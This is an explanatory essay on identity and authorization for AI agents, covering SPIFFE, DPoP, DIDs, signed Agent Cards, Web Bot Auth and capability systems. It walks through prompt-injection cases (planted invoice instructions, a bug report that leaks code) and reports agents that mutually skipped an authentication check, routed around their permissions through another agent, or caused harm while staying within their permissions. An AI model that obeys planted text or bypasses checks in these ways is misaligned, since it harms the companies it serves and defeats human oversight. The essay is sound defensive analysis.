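The attestation covers the machine, the user and the program file, but not the text that A2 reads. It may not cover the model either, because a harness often calls a model that runs on a vendor's servers. If the vendor replaces that model, the program file still has the same hash, and SPIRE issues the same identity as before.

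### Binding a token to a key

Many services accept OAuth tokens but not SPIRE's certificates. In that case, A2's harness can use its certificate to authenticate to the login server and obtain a token. To prevent a thief from using a copy, the server can bind the token to A2's key by adding a field called "cnf", short for confirmation:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "sub": "agent-a2",
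  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "exp": 1796379300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of A2's public key>" }
}
```

One of two common ways to use this field is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), in which the harness attaches a short signed statement to each request. Besides the request details that Otsuka and colleagues list, the statement contains A2's public key and a hash of the token. The repository hashes the public key and compares the result with the token's "cnf" field. It then verifies the signature, checks the other details against the request, and can reject a statement it has already received.

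The other way uses mutual TLS. The "cnf" field contains a hash of A2's certificate, and the repository compares it with the certificate at the other end of the connection. The harness doesn't have to sign a statement for each request, but the token stops working when A2 gets a new certificate. If certificates change hourly, the harness needs new tokens at least every hour.

NIST says that DPoP can mitigate "many token theft scenarios". It can't help if an intruder takes over the harness, which will sign whatever the intruder asks. DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so it can show that someone used A2's key to update a supplier's record, but not which account number they sent.

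### Keeping the key away from the model

Binding makes the private key the main target for theft. A model can repeat anything in its context, so the key should never be there. A harness or a separate service can hold the key and sign requests on the model's behalf. Clinton describes a stricter rule at Anthropic, that the environment where an agent runs should never hold "a credential worth stealing".

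This is harder with a coding agent, because the model can run commands. If A1's commands run under the same operating-system user as its harness, they may be able to read the harness's files. They may even meet SPIRE's conditions and obtain A1's certificate, especially if the administrator registered only the user and not the program file. The company should run the commands under a different user or, better, in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little access to anything outside it.

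Laptops present a similar problem. A1 may have its own account at the repository, but if it runs under Ana's user account on her laptop, it can access her saved logins. NIST suggests a hardened harness or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. Without one, A1 could use Ana's logins instead of its own account.

A proxy that adds credentials to outgoing requests keeps those credentials away from the model, and Thakker considers it the only way to do so when a service accepts only a fixed key. But in the Help Net Security interview, Thakker also lists ways proxies go wrong. A proxy may attach credentials to any request the agent makes, including one that an attacker has planted. A company may keep the store of secrets on the same machine as the agent, which only moves the secrets. And if the proxy uses one credential for both A1 and A2, they look identical in the repository's log,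 so the company has recreated the shared account. The proxy therefore needs to know which agent is calling and use a different credential for each.

### Types, instances and tasks

Giving every agent its own account could mean one account per type of agent, per running instance or per task. Suppose Ana's company has 40 types of agent and starts each 500 times a day.

With one account per type, the company has 40 accounts, few enough for each to have an owner who understands what the agent is for. Permissions can stay the same from day to day, and someone can compare A2's behaviour this week with last week's. But if ten copies of A2 are working through the month's invoices and one follows a planted instruction, the log can't be used to identify that copy because all ten appear as "A2", and disabling the account stops them all.

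Giving each instance its own identity would distinguish the ten copies, but it would also create 20,000 new names a day. Nobody can write permission rules for individual names before they exist, so the rules would still have to refer to the type of agent. The company would also have to record who started each instance and why.

An identity for each task lets the company limit access to what the job requires. In OpenAI's description, an employee's request creates a task, often represented by a token that links the employee, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for one service and action. A token for the parser bug would let A1 open the parser but no other part of the code, even if A1's account had wider access.

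However, someone has to decide in advance what the task requires. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. NIST warns that people who get too many of these requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

A company can combine all three by assigning permissions and an owner to the type and including an instance number and a task number in every token. An investigator who finds a bad entry can then see which agent made it, which copy was running and what job it was doing.

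Two copies of A2 on the same machine run the same file under the same user, so they match the same SPIRE registration entry. They receive the same certificate and private key, and the repository can't tell their signatures apart. Each copy could choose an instance number and include it in its requests, but a compromised copy could use another's. To prevent this instance spoofing, which Chan and colleagues describe, the system that starts the copies has to assign the numbers and give each copy its own key. Containers make this easier because the software that manages them gives each one a unique identifier that SPIRE can check. The company then needs a registration entry for every container.

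Subagents are even harder to separate. If A1 starts five of them inside one harness, they appear to the operating system as a single process. Only the harness can identify which subagent made a request, so a log that names the subagents is only as reliable as the harness.

### NIST's project

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They suggested three settings, in which agents help staff with everyday work, analyse security data, or write and deploy software. Besides SPIFFE, they listed SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems.

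Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts over 600 formal responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a conference session with Galluzzo, says most came with dozens of pages of attachments. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards than to develop a new approach for agents. NIST also decided to cover consumers' agents, which the concept paper had left for possible later work.

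The August blog post was the first in a series that grew out of these comments. NIST has since published a summary of the responses, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites further comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and covers the same technologies as "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to make the change.

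*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, October 2026) sets out ten principles for such systems, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and the company should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter.

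The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so a persuasive instruction in an invoice can't expand A2's permissions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI advises companies to authenticate people through their normal single sign-on and agents through workload identity where the systems support it. It warns against long-lived or shared keys.

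Zero trust is a security approach in which a company verifies every request and assumes an intruder may already be inside. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026) calls for identities based on cryptographic keys and permissions that cover one task at a time. It arranges its controls in three tiers, which Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) describes as running from basic requirements to measures for the highest-stakes environments.

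Clinton describes a narrow account in use at Anthropic. The company's incident-response agent can send Slack messages, draft new documents, and read production logs, which contain no personal data, but it can't edit or delete anything or change permissions. Claude Tag, an agent that teams can use in shared workspaces such as Slack, also runs under a service account. By July 2026, an internal system similar to Claude Tag was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The system works in temporary virtual machines, separate from the company's production keys, and a person reviews the code before anyone uses it.

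The two companies differ over personal assistants. OpenAI wants the agent to have its own identity even when it works for one employee. Clinton accepts the employee's own credential in that case, but wants the employer's monitoring system to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

### Too many identities, and old ones

The Kantara Initiative, an industry body that works on digital identity, planned to extend its risk framework to AI agents but found them so different that it wrote a separate one. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, Kantara was concerned that people can create agents without any standard way of issuing credentials, and can copy those agents in large numbers. An agent may also exist for seconds or indefinitely. The risks covered in the new framework include orphaned identities, which remain after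 a company retires an agent, and dormant credentials, which still work although nobody uses them.

At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov said that some people now have more than a hundred agents working for them. Issuing identities to that many agents can be automated. An administrator registers A2 once, and SPIRE then issues its certificates without anyone's approval. Reviewing the identities is harder to automate. Clinton says that reviewing a risk register every quarter isn't enough to govern systems that change faster than staff can document them, and suggests using agents to help with the reviews.

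One disadvantage of separate accounts is that they can be abandoned. If A1 works through Ana's login, closing her account when she leaves the company also ends A1's access. With its own account, A1 may keep working for months after she leaves, with no one in charge of it. NIST warns that other agents may find leftover credentials and use them to gain more access.

Short-lived certificates remove part of this risk, because a stolen or forgotten certificate soon expires. But if the company retires A2 without deleting its registration, anyone who can start the old program on the right machine will get a new certificate. An administrator can give the registration an end date, so A2's owner has to renew it. The company can also connect its agent inventory to its staff records, so when Ana leaves, A1 gets a new owner or loses its account. Fixed keys for outside services work until someone cancels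 them, so they need to be handled separately.

### When the agent changes and the account doesn't

Kantara also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions and the trust placed in it stay the same. For example, after a change of model, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a fix, which it had not done before.

Clinton concludes that companies should set permissions based on what an agent could do with them, not on the limits of today's model. The incident-response agent's account was narrow enough that, in Clinton's assessment, the worst likely outcome was a proposed code change containing a line from a production log, and a person had to review the change.

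However, the agent didn't have permission to write code. It got the code written by asking another agent that did, so a reviewer who looked only at the first agent's account would have underestimated what it could get done. If the second agent submits such a change under its own name, the repository's log will be accurate but will omit the agent that had the idea. Anthropic's staff could reconstruct what happened because the request was in Slack and they had the first agent's reasoning.

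OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data or autonomy, or starts running somewhere else. Anthropic had changed only the model, so a company that followed this list literally might have skipped the review. A company could cover model changes that the vendor announces by recording the model's version with the agent's identity and requiring the owner to approve each new version.

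## The case for credentials that strangers can check

A2 finds that the account number on an invoice doesn't match the one on the company's supplier list. The obvious next step is to ask the supplier, which has its own agent, B1, to answer questions about payments. But the two companies share no login server. Ana's employer can issue A2 a workload certificate, but the supplier has no reason to recognise the authority that signed it. A2 also can't tell whether B1 belongs to the supplier. Verifying B1 matters more here, because anyone posing as the supplier can confirm false bank details.

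Companies that regularly trade with each other can exchange keys by hand. But a company with 300 suppliers would need 300 such arrangements, and agents that deal with each other only once would never have one. Some researchers and standards groups therefore want agents to carry signed credentials that a stranger can check immediately.

### The 2024 proposal

Chan and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind. Their ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string for one agent instance, and attributes, which can be any information that helps another party decide how to deal with that instance. As initial attributes, they suggested the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created.

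Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user's agent starts subagents with several AI vendors and has them make scam calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID, and the police follow the links from those IDs back to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably trace the callers through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

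The supplier can rely on A2's ID only if the ID arrived unaltered, its stated author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presented it, and the supplier trusts the author. Chan and colleagues argued that existing cryptography could secure the first three conditions, and they set aside the question of trust in the author. They recommended only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people, and wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs.

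### Decentralized identifiers and verifiable credentials

Many later designs use two standards from the W3C, a web standards body. One is the decentralized identifier, or DID, a name such as "did:example:a2" that its holder can create without asking an account provider. Anyone can look up the DID and get a short document listing the holder's public keys. The document may be on an ordinary web server or on a ledger, a database that many parties copy and no single party can change unnoticed.

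A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims about the holder of a DID. A2's might look like this:

```
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:example:company-register",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:example:a2",
    "operator": "Ana's company",
    "purpose": "invoice queries"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
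    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4071",
    "statusListCredential": "<address of the issuer's list>"
  },
  "proof": "<issuer's signature>"
}
```

The full exchange has eight steps:

1. Ana's company generates a pair of keys for A2 and publishes a DID document containing the public key.
2. A2's harness sends the issuer a signed request. The issuer checks the claims in whatever way it thinks adequate, signs the credential and returns it. The harness keeps it in a wallet, which is software for storing keys and credentials.
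3. A2 contacts B1, and B1's harness replies with a random number as a challenge.
4. A2's harness puts the credential and the random number into a message called a presentation and signs it with A2's private key. The presentation should also name B1 as the recipient. Otherwise an impostor could get A2 to answer B1's challenge and pass the answer on as its own.
5. B1's harness looks up A2's DID, verifies the signature on the presentation and compares the random number with the one it sent.
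6. B1's harness looks up the issuer's DID and verifies the issuer's signature on the credential. It also checks the dates and confirms that the credential is about the same DID that signed the presentation. Without that comparison, a thief could present A2's credential under the thief's own key.
7. B1's harness checks whether the issuer has revoked the credential. The issuer publishes a long string of ones and zeros with a place for each credential, and a one at position 4071 would mean that A2's is no longer valid. Because B1's harness downloads the whole list, the issuer doesn't learn which credential it was checking.
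8. The supplier's rules determine whether this issuer is one that B1 should accept for this kind of claim.

The agents then swap roles, so that A2's harness can check B1. The issuer takes no part in the conversation.

If every step succeeds, the supplier can be sure that someone able to use A2's private key has just answered the challenge. It also knows that the issuer signed these claims about A2's DID, that nobody has altered them, and that the issuer hadn't revoked them when it last published its list. How reliable the claims are depends on how carefully the issuer checked them. The supplier can't tell from the exchange which model A2 is running or whether A2 has just read a planted instruction. It also can't assume that Ana's company wanted A2 to ask this question, unless the credential covers that.

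### When the model runs the checks

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues built a small version of this exchange. They set up two domains, representing two organisations, with two agents in each. Within each domain, one agent issued a credential to the other. Agents from the two domains then checked each other's credentials over A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for communication between agents. A test ledger run by the province of British Columbia held the public keys.

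A language model can't compute signatures itself, so the researchers gave each agent tools for signing and verifying. But they let the model decide the order of the steps, with only a description of the procedure in its prompt. They wanted the model to judge claims written in ordinary language and adapt the procedure to the situation.

The tests used models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, running the issuance procedure 100 times per model in each domain and the check between domains ten times. Agents using GPT-4.1 almost always completed the check between domains and the issuance in one domain. They often failed to complete the issuance in the other domain, although their instructions were largely the same. The two domains used different software frameworks, which supplied the tools in different ways. Some agents forgot data they had already received. Others authenticated each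 other and then waited indefinitely instead of starting the next step. Models also dropped or misspelled credential fields, which made the signatures invalid.

A miscopied credential is a nuisance but not a danger, because it fails the check. In one run, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed, without any attacker involved, that checking only one side was enough. The issuing agent then issued a credential, contrary to its instructions. Newer models would probably copy credentials more accurately than the old ones used in these runs, but if two agents can agree to skip a check, an attacker can try to talk them into it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code handle the credentials, while the model would still decide when to start a conversation and what to disclose.

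### Checking the agent's current state

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary code to verify signatures and credentials. Each agent has two pairs of keys. An administrative key controls the DID document, and an operational key signs everyday messages. Someone who steals the operational key can impersonate the agent, but can't change the DID document to lock out the agent's operator.

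The issuer tests the agent before signing anything. It confirms who controls the agent, queries the tools the agent claims to have, and runs standard benchmarks. To check which model the agent uses, it asks the agent for some text and looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model adds to its output and anyone can detect with public data.

When two agents meet, they exchange credentials and then run two further tests. In a readiness probe, the verifier sets a small task with a time limit, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing a hash of the passage. The passage changes each time, so an old answer won't work. In a context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation so far. If the hashes differ, one of them has lost or altered part of the record.

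Registering an agent took about 15 seconds on a test version of the Ethereum ledger and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the real one. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents running it at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the ledger and the model. That delay is acceptable before a company changes a supplier's bank details, but it would burden agents that make many brief requests to strangers.

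Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has almost no chance of forging an agent's identity or state if the cryptography is sound and the agents' controllers and issuers behave correctly. Their experiments measured speed and cost but included no attacks. The proof defines readiness by what the verifier can observe, so an agent that secretly passed the test job to a more capable one would count as ready. The context check covers only the conversation the two agents share, so the hashes would still match if A2 had already read an instruction planted in an invoice. The authentication procedure checks expiry dates but not revocation.

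### Linking an agent to its owner

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a framework in which an agent's identity has four parts: a hash of the model's weights with other details of its configuration, a record of its normal behaviour, its DID, and signed statements of who owns it and what the owner allows it to do. The paper offers proofs and a worked example but no working system.

In the example, Alice owns a trading bot whose response time averages 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The monitoring system allows a change of up to three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, the system warns Alice that someone may have replaced the model. A rise of 30 milliseconds would not have triggered a warning.

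Alice revokes the bot's permission to trade while a $50,000 trade is already waiting. The framework holds large trades for 64 blocks of the ledger, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice submits hers 5 blocks after the trade, so it is final by block 25 and the ledger rejects the trade at block 64. Without the delay, the trade might have gone through first. The drawback is that the delay applies to every large trade, including the ones Alice wants.

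### Signed Agent Cards

Before A2 can ask B1 for a credential, it has to find out how to reach B1. In the A2A protocol, B1 publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its address, abilities and accepted login methods. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that a client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent, so someone who alters or replaces the card can send the client to a different server or remove a login requirement.

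A signature on the card protects against this. Reordering the card's fields would change its hash, so the signer puts the card into a standard form before signing it, and the client does the same before verifying the signature. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature identifies the key and the address from which the client can fetch it. But an impostor can also sign a false card and give the address of their own key. A2's harness therefore needs a list of signers it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) likewise advises operators to decide which issuers to trust and what to do when a key or card is revoked.

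Version 1.0 of A2A makes it optional for publishers to sign their cards, but clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2's toolkit, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an impostor can leave the signature out.

A genuine signature doesn't make the card accurate, either, because an agent can be truthful about its identity and still misstate what it can do. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the work by exaggerating its abilities on its card.

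### Signed web requests

A2 may also need to visit ordinary websites, which often recognise automated visitors by their internet address and user-agent string. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, so a protocol called Web Bot Auth adds a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version.

The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs its requests and includes that address, and the website fetches the keys, verifies the signature and stores the keys for later visits. The address identifies the agent, so the operator can replace a key without losing the reputation it has built up.

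A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A signature may cover only the website's name and the address of the keys. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page address and a digest of the request's contents.

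The protocol has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals a key, the operator can remove it from the published set, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the set expire. In the draft's example, that takes up to a day.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The IETF's history of the document (2026) shows that a working group approved its first version on September 1. Some companies already use the protocol. In May 2026, Google published instructions for verifying its signatures, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs some requests from Google-Agent. CHEQ, which sells bot-detection software, reports that OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent. Akamai, which handles traffic for many websites, verifies the signatures and lets its customers allow, delay, challenge or block the agents it recognises.

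Cloudflare, a similar company, has a category for agents that individual users direct. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the platform running such an agent signs the agent's requests. A website can then recognise the platform, but not necessarily Ana or her agent. This is partly deliberate, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, as Meunier and Major warn. An operator that wants websites to tell A1 from A2 should give each its own key and publish the keys separately. The protocol doesn't cover delegation, so the signature doesn't show whom an agent is acting for.

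Web Bot Auth wouldn't have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because it is for operators that want websites to recognise their agents. An operator that expects a refusal can leave out the signature or start again at a new address. Websites can't infer anything from a missing signature, since most web traffic has none.

### One operator with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent parties. Suppose the supplier limits each outside agent to ten price enquiries a day, to stop competitors from copying its whole catalogue. An operator with 1,000 DIDs can make 10,000 enquiries a day, all with valid signatures and without any agent impersonating another.

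The proof of the "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" theorem in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* covers only an attacker who poses as a particular registered agent. To deter mass registration, the framework relies on the ledger's fees, which the paper calls prohibitively expensive for attackers. Xu and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.88 per identity for their own system. At that price, 1,000 identities would cost $880, which might deter a spammer but is unlikely to deter someone trying to manipulate a market.

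A better defence is to require every credential to name a responsible person or company, and to apply limits to owners instead of agents. The supplier would then allow ten enquiries per company, however many agents the company runs. *AICID* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that write scientific papers. Before registering such a system, its operator must log in with an ORCID, an identifier for human researchers. If a paper contains fabricated data, the record identifies the person who registered the system.

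The defence is only as strong as the owners' identities. Anyone with an email address can open an ORCID account, and in some countries a new company costs little. A stricter rule would require proof that each owner is a different person, which is itself a hard problem. Owners can also lend their credentials. Chan and colleagues think the risk to the lender's reputation might discourage this. They are less hopeful about stopping people from using an ID to obtain something for someone else, as when an adult buys alcohol for a minor.

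Naming an owner doesn't guarantee compensation either. The ledger can prove that Alice accepted responsibility for the bot, but it can't make her pay more than she deposited. A2's owner is easier to hold to account, because the supplier already has a contract with Ana's company and could sue it.

### Issuers nobody should trust

An operator with 1,000 agents can also set up an issuer that certifies all of them as safe. The signatures on those credentials would be valid, so B1 would reject them only if its harness had a list of acceptable issuers that didn't include this one, and somebody has to compile that list.

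Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers, but they suggest adapting eIDAS, a European Union regulation under which authorities supervise and list trusted issuers for people and organisations. Web browsers rely on similar lists of certificate authorities. Such lists work, but they give their maintainers much of the central control that decentralized identifiers were supposed to remove.

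For payments, this may be a reasonable trade-off. Banks and company registers already verify businesses, and a credential from one of them would be strong evidence to A2 that B1 belongs to the supplier. It is much less clear who could issue a useful credential certifying that an agent resists prompt injection.

### Tracking

An agent that presents the same DID everywhere can be tracked. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that follow people from one website to another. Two shops could compare their records and find that the same agent had visited both. A long-lived agent's visits could reveal a lot about its user, even if the ID contained no personal information.

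Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one claim in a credential without revealing the others. The issuer combines each claim with a different random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes instead of the claims. To prove that it works for Ana's company, A2 reveals that claim and its random number. B1's harness computes the hash and finds it in the signed list. Without the random numbers, B1's operator could guess the hidden claims and check the guesses against the list. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard, would apply this method to Agent Cards.

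Even if A2 hides the claims, two suppliers that see the same signed list can recognise A2 from it as easily as from a name. To prevent this, A2 would need a different DID and a different credential for each supplier. But changing identifiers also lets a badly behaved agent escape its history and makes Sybil attacks easier.

One compromise is for A2 to use a different DID with each supplier while the issuer keeps a private record linking those DIDs to Ana's company. The issuer could show the record to investigators if something goes wrong. However, Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such databases and that governments could force companies to hand over users' identities.

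### The model behind the signature

A2's harness holds its private key, so the company can replace the model and continue to sign as A2. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* would put a hash of the model's weights on the ledger, but the owner keeps the weights secret, so outsiders can't compare the hash with the model that is running. The framework therefore monitors behaviour, and would miss a replacement whose measured behaviour stayed within the limits. The watermark test in AgentDID checks the model only at the time the issuer runs the test. The operator could switch models the next day, or forward the issuer's prompt to a genuine copy of the claimed model while using a different one for its work.

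Whoever runs the model is better placed to identify it. Chan and colleagues want AI vendors to issue IDs for the instances they host and to change the system's part of the ID whenever the model changes. If Ana's company uses a vendor's model, the vendor could confirm which version handled a given session. When a company runs its own model, the nearest equivalent is special hardware that attests to the software running on it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* leaves out this hardware so that its framework can work on ordinary machines.

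Even if the supplier knew which model A2 was running, it wouldn't know whether someone had manipulated A2. Chan and colleagues imagine a vendor or auditor scanning an agent's history for planted instructions and adding a certificate to its ID just before the agent deals with a stranger. To certify A2, the auditor would have to read everything A2 had read, including the company's other invoices, and could still miss a well-disguised instruction.

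## The case against relying on identity

Critics of agent identity point to cases in which every signature is valid but the agent may be following planted instructions. Most accept the cryptography but object that a correctly identified agent can still do harm, that a service shouldn't decide what a program may do based on its identity, and that malicious agents won't register.

### Harm by a correctly identified agent

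Responding in March 2026 to a NIST request for views on agent security, Anthropic (2026) argued that the agency's guidance covered only outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one. The guidance had no category for an uncompromised agent that does harm while staying within its permissions and pursuing its user's goal.

The submission gives three examples. A user asks an agent to delete the emails from last month and from a particular person, meaning emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. An agent without access to email sends a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. An agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters in shared storage and public information.

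In all three cases, the logs could contain the correct agent and user, and every permission would be valid, so an investigator looking for a break-in wouldn't find one. NIST's guide to incident response defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", and Anthropic points out that these agents arguably had that authority.

Anthropic concludes that companies should worry less about whether someone can compromise an agent and more about how much damage would follow. An agent that makes payments, for example, doesn't need permission to pay just anyone. But narrow permissions don't solve every case. To prevent the salary inference, the company would have had to block the agent from documents it may have needed for its job.

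Planted instructions that hijack an agent make relying on identity even riskier. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed newer kinds of credential, including zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and identifiers that become invalid if anyone changes the model. They found that none "can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or adversarially manipulated". They reached the same conclusion about audit logs and about secure hardware, which would run a hijacked agent just as it would any other.

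Some researchers would attach rules of behaviour to an agent's identity and have software enforce them while the agent runs. Otsuka and colleagues object that such rules apply only to actions, so the software would not stop an agent that obeys them all while pursuing the wrong aim.

Defenders of identity can reply that they never claimed it proves good intentions. Otsuka and colleagues themselves call a valid credential necessary but not sufficient. If several agents shared an account, the company in the salary example couldn't tell which of them had opened the documents, and couldn't restrict that one afterwards. Anthropic also wants developers to identify their agents to websites.

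This reply is sound. The objection shows that identity has limits, but it refutes only the stronger claim that a service can trust an agent because it has verified the agent's identity.

### The confused deputy

A deeper objection is that permissions based on identity can themselves cause harm. In 1988, Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers:

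1. Customers used Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file in which to write debugging information.
2. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it the right to write to any file in that directory.
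3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging information.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write there. It did, so it overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had correctly identified the program making the request. The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

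The obvious repairs didn't work well. Tymshare could have programmed the compiler not to write to the billing file, but the directory contained other sensitive files and might later contain more. It could have stopped the compiler from writing debugging information anywhere in the directory, but some people might have had good reason to put it there. Tymshare added a command that let a program select either its own authority or the customer's. This fixed the compiler, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and not all authority concerned files.

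Prompt injection can put A1 in the compiler's position. Suppose A1 can read all of the company's code and also reply to customers' bug reports. An outsider with no access to the repository files a report containing text that leads A1 to include private code in its reply. A1's token correctly names both A1 and Ana, but that doesn't prevent the leak. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted text makes an agent act with the authority of the person at the top of the chain.

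A1 is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which input came from the customer, so they could tie the customer's authority to that input. A model receives Ana's request and the bug report as one stretch of text and has no reliable way to keep the authority of each separate.

Common software for building agents leaves this problem to developers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are authorized.

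In a demonstration with simulated payments, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed request in place of a hijacked model's output. The request was to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a checkpoint Mellafe Zuvic had built, blocked the same request because the new account wasn't on a list written by the operator. The list has to come from outside the model because planted text could otherwise change both the list and the request.

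ScopeGate also blocked all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. But such checkpoints can have bugs. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number.

### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was to grant access through capabilities rather than by checking identity. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, so the holder doesn't have to give a name. Most systems instead keep an access control list for each resource, naming the accounts that may use it.

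In a capability system, Tymshare's compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging information would have supplied a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for it.

The same approach could protect the company's code from A1. When Ana assigns a bug, the harness could give A1 only the capabilities to read the parser, write one draft change and reply to one bug report. If an attacker planted instructions to fetch code from another project, A1 would have no capability for that code to present to the repository, even though Ana could open it herself.

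Capabilities also suit software that starts and stops constantly. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that access lists are hard to maintain when the parties on them keep changing, so in practice the lists name broad accounts. A capability system can give each running program its own rights.

They also describe how to withdraw access. The company gives A1 a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the repository, and keeps the forwarder's off switch for itself. When the company turns the forwarder off, A1 still holds its capability, but neither that capability nor any copies A1 has passed on can be used to reach the repository.

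But A1 could still paste private parser code into its reply, because the job requires it to read the parser and answer the customer. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), prove that capabilities can't prevent every attack of this kind. They work when the attacker has to name the target, as Tymshare's customer did. They can fail when the attacker only influences how the deputy chooses among its own capabilities. Prompt injection often works in this second way, because a model constantly chooses what to do with its tools after reading text from strangers. Rajani and colleagues also show that tracking where data came from can prevent attacks that capabilities miss.

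### Combining narrow rights with tracking

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts both methods between an agent and its tools. The model generates each proposed call with a stated purpose. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow the call and issues a short-lived signed token if it does. The token permits one action on one resource, for a limited number of uses. A gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

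The engine also checks where sensitive values come from. An agent may pay an account that Ana names, but the engine refuses if the account number appears only in an invoice, which the policy treats as untrusted. A policy can also prevent an agent from having two rights at once, such as reading private data and contacting outsiders. This would have stopped A1 from leaking code to the author of the bug report, but it would also have stopped A1 from answering honest customers while it had access to private code.

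An agent can pass on a token only in a weaker form. Suppose the original allows action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* uses, an expiry time *e*, and at most *d* further handovers. The new token, marked with primes, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A1 could therefore give a subagent one of its remaining uses, but couldn't give it a new right or more time.

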